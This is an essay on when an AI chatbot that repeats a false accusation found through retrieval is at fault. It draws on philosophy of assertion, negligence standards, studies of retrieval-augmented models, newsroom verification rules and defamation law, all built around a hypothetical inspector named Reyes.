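A duty to retract also doesn't show that the original assertion broke a norm. Kvanvig can say that the clerk takes back the content, and Williamson can say that the clerk repairs the result of an excusable violation. Either way, the user should hear that Reyes retired.

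If the user shows a chatbot the Gazette's correction during the same conversation, the chatbot can retract its claim by saying, "My earlier answer was wrong. Reyes retired." Answering later questions correctly isn't enough, because the user may not notice that the new answers conflict with the old one. Once the conversation ends, the chatbot may never interact with that user again. It might retrieve the correction in another conversation and give someone else the right answer, but that wouldn't retract the accusation for the user who was told it.

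The provider can sometimes correct an answer when the model can't. If it logged which answers relied on the article, it could add a correction to the saved conversations and notify the users who have accounts. For anonymous users, it could publish a notice, though this might spread the accusation to people who had never heard it. The notice can reduce that risk by not mentioning falsified records, as in "An earlier answer about why Anna Reyes left her post was wrong. She retired."

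In the formal model, an assertion counts as maintained as long as the speaker still believes it, so a provider could avoid ever having to retract anything by never looking for corrections. Icard and colleagues leave to future work the duty to inform oneself, including before letting an assertion stand. For a provider, that duty would mean at least reading complaints and checking whether a source has withdrawn a serious accusation.

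Their model also assumes that a speaker who has changed his mind can still reach the hearer. Someone who can't would violate persistent honesty through no fault of his own. "Excuse" seems the right word here, because he still owes the hearer a correction even though he can't give it. A provider may have such an excuse if it keeps no record of its readers in order to protect their privacy, but not if it has a list of the affected accounts and doesn't contact them.

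## When repeating a falsehood is negligent

A speaker who repeats a falsehood is excused only if he took enough care. That depends on whether he could have foreseen that the claim might be false, whether he could have checked it, and whether checking was worth the effort. If all three were true and he repeated the claim unchecked, he was negligent.

Suppose the clerk tells a caller that Reyes was dismissed, and his only source is an anonymous blog. He could have foreseen that the post might be wrong. Reyes's reputation was at stake, and calling the personnel office would have taken a few minutes. If he gives a caller the library's Saturday hours from the library's own website, he has little reason to expect a mistake, and an error would mean a wasted trip. Phoning the library to confirm would not be worth the trouble.

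The clerk's intentions don't come into any of this, which makes negligence an attractive standard for AI systems.

### What makes a falsehood negligent

Evans and colleagues define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is "unacceptably likely to be false", where it "should have been feasible for an AI system to understand this". The definition refers to likelihood because people assessing a statement often can't be sure whether it is false. How much risk is acceptable depends on the context. A statement that is probably true can still be unacceptably likely to be false if its wording suggests far more confidence than is warranted.

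The second condition concerns information and ability. The relevant information includes anything the system could easily have looked up, and anything its developer or owner should have given it. Relying on an outside source is negligent only if there were no good reasons to believe it. To judge ability, Evans and colleagues suggest comparing the system with similar ones in the same situation. In their example, a system selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all comparable systems would have said something more accurate, even if only "I don't know". The standard isn't lowered for a system that is weaker than its competitors, because otherwise companies could escape blame by releasing weak systems.

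Evans and colleagues prefer this standard to one based on intent or belief for several reasons. It is unclear whether current systems have either, and a false statement can do the same harm whether or not the system believes it. A rule against stating what one disbelieves would also reward developers for building systems whose beliefs nobody can identify. The rule might also reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods, because the system could then state them without breaking the rule.

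Their remaining reason applies especially well to retrieval. A company's spokesperson may sincerely say something her colleagues know is false, and we might still say the company lied. Similarly, one part of an AI system could select the anonymous blog, another could summarise it, and a third could write the answer about Reyes from the summary. Perhaps no part stated anything it disbelieved, but the system as a whole could have avoided making the accusation.

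### Honesty and competence

One objection is that this confuses honesty with competence. Someone who is bad at arithmetic isn't dishonest when he gets a sum wrong. Some writing about AI does conflate the two. *When helpfulness backfires*, a paper on false medical information, defines honesty in language models as providing factually accurate and logically sound information. By that definition, the reliable-source answer about Reyes is dishonest, even though the model relied on a good newspaper.

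Evans and colleagues avoid this confusion because they reserve "honest" for systems that state only what they believe. But their standard demands competence, so a system that does its best can still be negligent if comparable systems would have recognised the problem.

They reply that a system doesn't have to know the answer to every question, only what it does and doesn't know. If it is unsure, it can decline to answer or mention its uncertainty, which makes any falsehood much less severe. A clerk who can't tell a good source from a bad one can still say that he doesn't know why Reyes left.

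This requires less ability, but still some, because recognising one's own ignorance is a skill too, and searching can make models worse at it. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. About half of the questions, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", had no proper answer. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models rightly declined to answer, from 54.7% to 47.7%.

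The best response to the objection is probably to accept part of it. Negligence is a failure of care, and care requires some competence. A driver with poor eyesight shouldn't be on the road, even though he isn't lying about what he sees. Likewise, a provider can be at fault for letting a system that can't recognise a worthless source answer questions about people's misconduct, even if the system isn't dishonest.

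### What a check is worth

The best-known test of whether a precaution is worth taking comes from the American judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, two men from a tug misjudged the lines that held a row of six barges in New York Harbor, and the barges drifted off. One, the Anna C, ran into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. It sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. If he had been on board, he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

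Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

> B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he didn't want a barge to become its attendant's "prison". But the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and people moving barges in a hurry may be careless, so it was fair to expect someone on board during daylight working hours. The barge's owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking but none from the collision, which the attendant couldn't have prevented.

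Like the men from the tug, the Gazette's reporter made the first mistake, but that doesn't excuse everyone else who could have limited the damage. Reporters sometimes mix people up, just as tug crews sometimes misjudge lines, and anyone who passes on a reporter's work can allow for this.

To see how the test would apply to a search, take some invented numbers. One more search costs 1 unit and lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 5% to 2%. The expected saving is the fall in probability multiplied by the harm:

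| Harm if the answer is wrong | Expected saving from the search | Cost of the search | Is the search owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 units | 0.03 × 500 = 15 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 units | 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 | 1 | No |

With these numbers, the search is required whenever the harm exceeds about 33 units. Falsely accusing a named inspector of fraud would presumably do much more harm than that, and getting a film's release year wrong would do less. A provider can't estimate the harm of every answer, but it can require its system to search more before accusing anyone of misconduct.

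The calculation uses the fall in probability because a search doesn't rule out error. If a further search would lower the chance only from 2% to 1.9%, it would prevent only 0.5 units of expected harm even when the harm is 500, so the search wouldn't be required. The model could then stop searching without negligence, although an expected harm of 10 units would remain. Reyes would bear that expected harm, while the provider and the user would save time and money. The test counts her loss in full but ignores whether she agreed to the risk, and some people will think she is owed more than an efficient amount of searching.

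Real searches also have diminishing returns. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, the first search improved its accuracy the most, and the gains levelled off at about seven searches. Across the nine models, allowing search at all roughly doubled the average computing cost of each correct response. More searching also made o4-mini worse at declining to answer when a question had no answer. In such cases a search can increase the chance of error, so its expected saving is negative. If no reliable page explains why Reyes left, a longer search may only find the anonymous blog.

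### What developers can foresee

A developer needs to foresee only that retrieved pages will sometimes contain errors and that the model will sometimes repeat them, not that the Gazette would make this particular mistake. Anyone who follows the research knows the first point. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that the usual design treats all retrieved documents as equally valid, whatever their origin. According to *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026), most systems also treat the retrieved passages as consistent with one another, although sources may be mistaken, ambiguous or out of date.

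Both papers propose remedies. *Source-Aware Reranking* multiplies each document's relevance score by a reliability weight for its type of source. Hossain and colleagues' system treats unresolved disagreement between passages as uncertainty about the answer. The first method could push an anonymous blog down the list, and the second could register the conflict between the Gazette and the page reporting Reyes's retirement. Neither would help much in the reliable-source variant, where a reputable newspaper is wrong and nothing contradicts it.

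*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also provides good evidence of how often models repeat a false document. It tested 15 systems on questions that each had already answered correctly without documents, this time supplying a passage that supported a particular wrong answer. In one example, the right answer was *Tomb Raider* and the passage supported *Uncharted*. Under a strict instruction, the system had to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. Under a softer one, it could rely on its own knowledge when that conflicted with the documents.

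The table shows how often the systems switched to the wrong answer on a set of trivia questions when the false statement came near the beginning of the text.

| Systems | Strict instruction | Softer instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large hosted models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.3% | 8.6% |
| Four small open models | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| Four agents trained to search | 47.7% | 36.9% |

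For GPT-5.6 the rates were 20.4% and 7.9%, and for Claude Opus 4.6 they were 16.1% and 6.6%. The difference shows that the error rate depends partly on whether the developer tells the model to trust its documents. In the conflict-with-training variant, where the model could have said that Reyes retired, a developer who chose the strict instruction made the false accusation more likely.

That choice could still be reasonable if the strict instruction also led models to correct more of their own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately on 500 questions with two small models. The strict instruction increased harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points without clearly increasing corrections. Larger models might benefit more. A news product also needs to follow its documents more closely than a trivia game does, because much of what the model learned in training will be out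 of date.

The experiment shows that even strong models will sometimes give up a correct answer for a false one in a document, so a provider can't claim to be surprised when its system does so. These figures aren't error rates for search products, however, because the researchers deliberately supplied a false page and turned off live search, so no system could look for a second one. In ordinary use, most pages are not false.

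### Whether a model can notice the problem

Calling an error negligent would be unfair if no available system could have recognised it. The evidence on whether systems can recognise false claims is mixed, and their success depends heavily on what they can compare a claim with.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether six models would compare sources. The models answered 587 questions about invented worlds, using a collection of 15,476 articles. Because the people and events were fictional, the models had to rely on what they found. Several independent articles contained accurate information, and each model could search and read for up to 100 rounds. When a single false article appeared at the top of the results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and some of the other models had similar drops. The models rarely searched further when the sources disagreed, and they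 remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

The models had a check available and didn't use it. GPT-5's score without the false article shows that it could find and combine the accurate ones reasonably well. But the experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The result also exposes a weakness in judging negligence by comparison with similar systems. If nearly all of them accept the top search result, each one looks normal. Evans and colleagues recognise that systems with similar incentives may make similar false statements, and suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though this could be expensive. Hand's opinion cites an 1843 case in which a court held a schooner liable for breaking loose and striking another ship because nobody was on board, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. Likewise,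 a provider shouldn't be able to defend its system merely by showing that its competitors' systems are just as careless.

Models prefer some kinds of source to others. Wan and colleagues (2024) studied what evidence models find convincing, but not how its source affects them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) pairs of conflicting claims about fictional entities, each attributed to a source. Eleven of the 13 preferred claims from government bodies and newspapers to claims from private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, the models favoured it over the government's. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, though usually not enough to restore their original ranking.

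The models also preferred a claim with any kind of source to a claim with none, and when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a low probability. These results may matter more for the weak-source variant, because they suggest that a model could rank an anonymous blog below the Gazette and still accept the blog's accusation when it has no other source. The test used multiple-choice questions and allowed no step-by-step reasoning, so a model that could think before answering might be more cautious.

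The apparent authority of a source can also make a model less critical. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on 2,685 false statements about academic subjects, 537 in each of five languages. In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor asked for search terms, study resources or academic papers about it, and often said where the statement came from. The models generally objected less often to these requests than when asked directly. They also pushed back less when the user credited the statement to a textbook than when the user credited it to a friend.

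Trusting textbooks more than friends is usually sensible, but these models also had evidence of their own, since they could often recognise a statement as false when asked. Mentioning a textbook seems to have made them less likely to use that ability. The claims came from users' prompts, and nobody tested whether a retrieved textbook page would have the same effect, but developers would be unwise to assume that it wouldn't.

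The study also tested a simple remedy, which was to begin the model's answer with "Wait a minute". This increased pushback, and for some models in English it raised the rate to the level seen with a direct question. It also led to some objections to true statements, so the burden in Hand's formula isn't zero. The remedy only helps if the model has some basis for doubt. In most variants of the Reyes case, the model has no information from training about her departure, so reconsidering wouldn't reveal that she had retired.

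Models' ability to recognize falsehoods varies with the subject, as medical claims show. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, every model tested consistently rejected eleven well-documented myths. But *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a much larger 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, with 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. It found that existing safety filters couldn't reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language. Famous myths have been refuted many times in the text that models learn from, unlike new claims in professional language or an accusation against an obscure bridge inspector.

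### The weak source and the contradicted source

In the weak-source variant, the model's flat answer is negligent. Anyone should expect anonymous accusations against named people to be false fairly often. By Evans and colleagues' definition, the model had no good reason to rely on the post. The preferences Schuster and colleagues found suggest that models can tell weak sources from stronger ones.

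Leaving the accusation out is a more important precaution than searching again, because another search may find nothing. The model would then have the same blog and nearly the same chance of being wrong. To use invented numbers again, if the post has a 40% chance of being false, a false accusation does 500 units of harm, and the user loses 20 units by not hearing the accusation, then leaving it out avoids an expected harm of 200 units and loses the user 20. Leaving it out would still be better even if these numbers were wrong by a wide margin. A model that searched ten times, found only the blog and then stated the accusation flatly would still be negligent.

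The contradicted-source answer is easier to judge because the model already has the correction. Comparing two pages in its input takes far less work than a new search, so the model would still have to compare them if the stakes were much lower. It is negligent to answer as though the sources agreed. The model doesn't have to accept the page on which Reyes retired, however. If that page were a careless staff profile and the Gazette had described the audit in detail, the Gazette might well be the better source.

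If the developer's limit on retrieved text cut off the second page, the model couldn't have made the comparison. The answer may still be negligent, because the definition includes information that the system could easily have looked up or that the developer should have provided. The fault then lies mainly in the limit. The system could easily have reached a page one result further down, but not one that only a long and unusual search would have found. How far it should look depends again on the harm, and for an accusation of falsifying safety records, a provider should have its system read quite far down the list.

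## How journalists handle claims they have not confirmed

Reporters also have to decide how much to check before repeating an accusation. A reporter writing about a dismissal almost never witnessed it, so news organisations have written rules for claims their staff can't confirm first-hand. In *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel argue that a discipline of verification separates journalism from entertainment, propaganda and fiction. Verification aims to establish what happened, so accurately relaying the Gazette's article would be only the start of the work.

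Some of the best-known rules come from Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), two agencies that supply news to other outlets, and from the voluntary code of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) in the United States. According to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), the society's members approved a revised code in October 2026, the first revision since 2014. The new code keeps the four main principles of the old one and addresses machine-generated content and fairness in reporting on allegations.

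### Original and independent sources

SPJ (2014) asks journalists to verify information before releasing it and to use original sources whenever possible. Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, a Reuters journalist or camera at the scene is generally the best source on an event, and a named source is usually better than an unnamed one. For Reyes, the personnel file is a better source than the Gazette, and the Gazette is better than another site's summary of it, because each retelling is another chance to confuse two inspectors.

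Reuters also wants two or more sources where possible. It publishes news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and with special authorisation. AP routinely requires more than one independent source and a manager's approval for anonymous material. It also bans quotations from social media posts whose authors it can't identify. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) extends the rules on anonymous sources to reports that AP picks up from other outlets. A reporter who found the accusation against Reyes only on an anonymous blog could not publish it under these rules.

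Two outlets that rely on the same report count as one source. Suppose a second newspaper, the Courier, rewrites the Gazette's article. If the Gazette's reporter confused two inspectors, the Courier repeats the mistake, and the papers' agreement shows only that the Courier copied correctly. Reuters forbids its journalists to cite sources in the plural when they have only one, and "Newspapers report that she was dismissed" would be similarly misleading. Copies are a particular hazard for language models, which Schuster and colleagues found could be swayed more by repetition than by a source's standing. A reporter can ask the Courier where it got the story, but a model has to look for signs of copying in the text, such as a credit to the Gazette, identical quotations or a shared mistake.

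An independent source must also confirm the part of the claim that is in doubt. If the bridge authority announced that it had dismissed "an inspector" for falsifying records, the announcement would not show that the Gazette had the right name. It would be about the other inspector, even though it would seem to confirm the Gazette's story.

### Attribution and the right of reply

AP's reporters must attribute any disputable fact that AP did not witness, gather or confirm itself. They must name the source in the sentence that first uses the information, and again later unless the source is perfectly clear from the context. Some newsrooms are less strict. Poynter's *Attribution and Sourcing* (2003) lists views that range from naming a source for everything the reporter doesn't know first-hand to the view that too much attribution clutters a story and that reporters should verify information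 instead. AP's rule is workable for a chatbot because it covers only disputable facts, so the chatbot doesn't need to cite a source when it says that Paris is in France.

*Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources*, an article on Journalism.co.uk, describes an earlier AP rule that credit for unconfirmed material should appear in the body of a story, not just as a link at the end. Under that rule, "She was dismissed" with a link to the Gazette is not properly attributed. AP's managing editor added that if another outlet's material turned out to be wrong, AP would name that outlet in its own correction, so AP expected to correct mistakes even when it had properly attributed them.

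Reuters likewise says that named sources are responsible for the information they provide, but that Reuters remains liable for its accuracy. A BBC case shows why attribution alone isn't enough. In May 2003 the radio reporter Andrew Gilligan broadcast an accusation, which he attributed to an anonymous official, that the British government had probably known a claim about Iraqi weapons was wrong before putting it in a dossier. Lord Hutton's inquiry found the accusation unfounded and criticised the BBC for letting the report go out before any editor had seen a script. The next edition of the BBC's editorial guidelines added the statement that "accuracy is more important than speed", which the law firm CMS welcomed in its note *New BBC Editorial Guidelines*.

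Some legal systems protect neutral reports of newsworthy accusations, but SPJ distinguishes legal access to information from an ethical justification for publishing it. SPJ also holds that private people have a greater right than public figures to control information about themselves. A newsroom might still have reason to publish a doubtful accusation against Reyes, because falsified inspection records could mean that a bridge is unsafe. It could also report the doubts about the records without naming her.

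SPJ wants journalists to seek out people accused of wrongdoing and let them respond. Reuters treats this as a duty of fairness and forbids its journalists to portray allegations as fact. The BBC guidelines in force since September 2025 put impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Asking Reyes for a response serves both impartiality and accuracy, since she is entitled to be heard and knows why she left.

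Reuters also tells its journalists to "be explicit about what you don't know" and to correct errors promptly and clearly. SPJ adds that corrections should be prominent. The British regulator Ofcom, whose code covers the BBC, requires due accuracy in news and expects broadcasters to correct significant mistakes quickly.

### The rules as a procedure

Put in order, the rules give a reporter roughly these steps:

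1. Trace the claim to whoever first made it, and find out how they knew.
2. Go to the people or records closest to the event.
3. Look for an independent source that confirms the disputed part.
4. Try to disprove the claim.
5. Put it to the person it accuses.
6. Decide whether the claim is well enough supported, and important enough, to publish.
7. If so, attribute whatever remains unconfirmed, include the response and say what is not known.
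8. Correct the story if it turns out to be wrong.

Attribution comes after the decision to publish, so it can't replace the earlier checks. In the reliable-source variant, a reporter would probably discover the mistake at the second or fifth step. The authority could confirm from its files that Reyes retired, and Reyes could confirm it herself. A model that can only search would find the Gazette's article, but no independent account and nothing that contradicts the article.

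The table shows how a chatbot could answer when asked why Reyes left, depending on how much has been checked. In the middle row, she really was dismissed.

| Stage | What the search has found | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | The Gazette article | "The Gazette reports that Reyes was dismissed for falsifying inspection records. I found no independent confirmation and no response from her." |
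| Confirmed by one independent source | The Gazette article, and the bridge authority's disciplinary decision, which names her | "The bridge authority dismissed Reyes for falsifying inspection records, according to its published decision. The Gazette also reported this. I found no response from her." |
| Contradicted | The Gazette article, and the authority's announcement of her retirement | "Reyes retired, according to the bridge authority. The Gazette gives a different account, which I could not confirm." |

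A cautious newsroom might publish nothing at the unconfirmed stage. A chatbot that has found only the anonymous blog should likewise withhold the claim and answer, "I found no reliable account of why she left." At the contradicted stage, the answer leaves out the Gazette's allegation because the authority is much closer to the event than the Gazette. If the user asks for more, the chatbot can describe the allegation together with the evidence against it.

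### Where the comparison with a newsroom breaks down

A chatbot can follow some of these rules as they stand, but others depend on things that only a newsroom can do.

| Newsroom rule | What an answering system can do |
|---|---|
| Use original sources | Follow it when the documents are online |
| Find independent confirmation | Search widely and compare the texts for signs of copying |
| Try to disprove the claim | Run searches for the opposite claim, such as "Reyes retirement" |
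| Attribute within the sentence | Follow it fully |
| Say what is not known | Follow it fully |
| Ask the accused person | Only look for a response that she has already published |
| Hold the story until it is ready | Leave the claim out of the answer |
| Have an editor approve it | Apply rules that the provider wrote in advance |
| Publish a visible correction | Correct itself within the conversation; the provider must do the rest |

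A model's inability to make phone calls matters most, because searching helps only when the correction is online. When it is, a model could check a dozen outlets and the authority's archive in less time than a reporter would need to find the right phone number.

Newsroom standards should still apply to a system that can't make calls. It has made fewer checks, so it has less support for what it tells people and should be more careful about accusations. A reporter who reads an article about a dismissal and confirms it with the authority can state it flatly, but a model that has only read the article should attribute the claim.

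The need to reply within seconds is also a weak excuse. Reuters says it is "better to be late than wrong", and under the Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 code, neither speed nor format excused inaccuracy. The draft of the new code, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, added technology to that list and made journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use. Response time is partly the provider's choice, since some research agents search for much longer before they answer. Writing "I found no independent confirmation" also takes no longer than writing the accusation.

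A newspaper decides whether to raise an accusation with the public, whereas a chatbot answers questions from users who may already have heard it. If a user asks whether Reyes falsified records, the user already knows of the accusation, and discussing the evidence does Reyes little further harm. Reuters makes a comparable exception for rumours that are moving financial markets, because readers need to know why prices are changing. A user who asks only why Reyes left may never have heard the accusation, so the chatbot has more reason to leave it out.

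A chatbot answers one person at a time, which limits the harm of each answer but makes mistakes harder to find. When the Gazette prints a false story about Reyes, her colleagues may read it and complain. If a chatbot tells only a prospective employer that she falsified records, perhaps nobody who knows better will see the answer. Newspapers depend on such complaints, and Reuters requires its staff to investigate them promptly. A chatbot's provider can't count on receiving them, so it has a reason to test the chatbot's answers itself.

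### Audits of AI answers about news

The largest audit of AI answers against news standards is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It builds on earlier work by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, scored more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

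EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious problems with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Including minor faults, 81% had some problem, according to the security association ASIS. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants, according to EBU's full report. A bad attribution can harm the outlet as well as the reader. In the unsupported-addition variant, a link to the Gazette would make the newspaper appear to have accused Reyes when it had not.

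The assistants had improved a little. ASIS notes that the BBC's study of February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, compared with 37% in the later study. (The 37% appears to cover only the comparable answers, as the figure for the whole study was 45%.)

The broadcasters have a stake in these results because assistants use their journalism and compete with them for audiences. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Journalists may also be strict about answers that misrepresent their own work, though they are well placed to notice such errors. The members want to repeat the research regularly, which would help because the 2025 figures describe assistants that their makers have since replaced.

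SPJ's draft code also asked journalists to challenge provably false claims and not to repeat them unverified, according to 24 Ore's *Gazetaria përballë AI-së, në SHBA propozohen rregulla të reja etike*. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, tests whether chatbots repeat such claims. It takes false claims from its own catalogue and presents each to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

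The rise in false claims is less alarming than it looks. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. If all the remaining responses rejected the false claim, the share of good answers rose from 51% to 65%. But among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share of answers that repeated a false claim also rose, from about 26% to 35%. The chatbots had in effect stopped holding stories back. They had also gained access to the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that this made them more accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

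Results for individual chatbots are less certain. The Decoder reports error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, which on 30 prompts would be three and five wrong answers. Perplexity, which had rejected every false claim in August 2024, repeated almost half of them a year later. NewsGuard chooses the claims, and its business benefits from concern about such errors. It also chooses claims it can prove false, so a refutation is often available to the chatbot, which makes the test closest to the contradicted-source variant. An obscure false accusation that nobody has refuted would be harder to catch.

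In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The rate was lower than in August, but NewsGuard had tested a different set of chatbots that month, on ten claims then spreading online, so the figures don't establish a trend. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products for its May 2026 edition.

For a newer test, the American broadcaster NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The AI summaries above search results warranted more caution, depending on the product, and people see these summaries without choosing to ask a chatbot.

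## Defamation law on repeating what others said

Reuters tells its journalists that it remains liable for the accuracy of what named sources say. Defamation law usually holds people liable for accusations they repeat too, but it protects some of them. Its rules and exceptions correspond fairly closely to the views that a model relaying content is a speaker, a conduit, a reporter or someone who relays a falsehood without fault.

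The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, defines a statement as defamatory if it tends to lower a person in the community's estimation or to deter others from dealing with that person (excerpted in Yale Law Tech, 2021). Liability also requires that the statement be false, that the defendant communicate it to somebody else without a privilege (a legal protection for certain publications), and that the defendant be at least negligent. Telling even one user that Reyes falsified inspection records counts as publication. Nobody can sue a model, so Reyes would sue its provider, and a court could hear her case without deciding whether models make assertions.

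### The republication rule

Under section 578 of the Restatement, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable "as if he had originally published it". English law has the same principle, called the repetition rule. As Lord Justice Ward explained in the Court of Appeal's *Roberts v Gable* (2007), if A makes a defamatory claim about B and C repeats it, C can't defend himself by proving that A said it. He has to prove that the claim about B is true, even if he believed A and named A as his source.

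In the reliable-source variant, an English provider with no other defence would have to prove that Reyes was dismissed for falsifying records, and she wasn't. Showing the court the Gazette article would not prove it, even if the answer had linked to the article or said "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed". In the United States, Reyes would still have to show at least negligence, which would be difficult when a good newspaper had printed the story and the search had found nothing to contradict it.

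Expressing doubt about a claim may not protect someone who repeats it either. In *Martin v. Wilson Publishing Co.*, a 1985 Rhode Island case described on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a newspaper reported a rumour that a local developer had committed arson. The newspaper wrote that some residents "stretch available facts", but the court held that the report could still be defamatory.

Judges have justified the rule in two ways. One is that people who repeat an accusation make it their own. This would make the repeater a speaker in the philosophers' sense, someone who presents the claim as true. But it fits the Rhode Island case badly, because the newspaper had distanced itself from the rumour. The other justification is that repetition does damage whatever the repeater thinks. Ward quotes an earlier judgment in which the harm done by the original speaker was "as nothing" compared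 with the harm done by the newspaper that broadcast his words. This explains the Rhode Island case without implying that the newspaper asserted the rumour. So although the republication rule treats repeaters like speakers, it is weak evidence that they assert what they repeat.

### Innocent dissemination and Section 230

A newsagent who sells the Gazette also passes on its accusation, usually without having read it. Under section 581 of the Restatement, a person who "only delivers or transmits" someone else's defamatory material is liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that it is defamatory. He has reason to know this if he has information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer it.

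Section 1 of the UK's *Defamation Act 1996* (since repealed for Scotland) gives a similar defence to people who were not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, if they took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication. Press Gazette links the section to the protection of newsagents, and mentions that John Major sued the chain WHSmith while he was prime minister.

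This defence is the law's version of the conduit. A search service that only listed the Gazette's article would have a reasonable claim to it. The 1996 Act also covers people who are only involved in operating a service by which a statement is "retrieved, copied, distributed or made available", which seems to describe a retrieval-augmented system. However, the user who asks about Reyes reads a sentence that the system composed. A system that chooses an article, selects a claim from it and writes an answer does more than transmit, although the provider could argue that the Gazette's reporter originated the accusation and the system merely reworded it. That argument fails completely in the case of the unsupported addition, because no earlier author made the accusation.

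American law gives online platforms stronger protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat the provider of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else, so a forum is generally not liable for a user's post accusing Reyes. Section 230's application to an AI answer depends on whether the answer counts as someone else's information.

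### Neutral reportage

In 1972, the editor of a bird journal sponsored by the National Audubon Society wrote about people who used its annual bird count to defend the insecticide DDT. He said that the count was rising because there were more birdwatchers, and that any "scientist" who said otherwise was being paid to lie or was parroting something he knew little about. He named nobody, so John Devlin of the New York Times telephoned to ask whom he meant, and eventually received five names. Devlin reached three of the scientists, who all rejected the charge, and the Times printed the accusation with their responses. Three of the five sued, and a jury awarded them $61,000 in total.

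In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the verdict. It held that the First Amendment protects journalists who accurately and neutrally report a responsible, prominent organization's serious accusation against a public figure, whatever they privately think of it. "What is newsworthy about such accusations is that they were made," the court explained. The editor testified that he had warned Devlin that the named scientists were not necessarily liars, but Devlin denied receiving this warning. The judges accepted the jury's implicit finding that Devlin had reported the editor accurately. They added that even an inaccurate report could be protected if the journalist reasonably and in good faith believed that it conveyed the charges correctly.

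The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Stuck in neutral* describes American courts as split on this privilege. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected it in *Norton v. Glenn* (2004). A local newspaper had reported a councilman's sexual accusations against the council president and the mayor. The jury held the councilman liable but cleared the newspaper because it had reported his words accurately without endorsing them. The trial judge had excluded evidence of whether the newspaper doubted the accusations. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial so that the two men could try to prove "actual malice", which means publishing something while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Publishing despite serious doubts counts as reckless. The court thought the existing standard already protected newspapers considerably, and that going further would protect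 people's reputations too little.

The Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* defends neutrally reporting others' accusations on the ground that an accusation may be newsworthy because it is outrageous. This is plausible when a councilman accuses the mayor, since voters learn something about the councilman even if he is lying.

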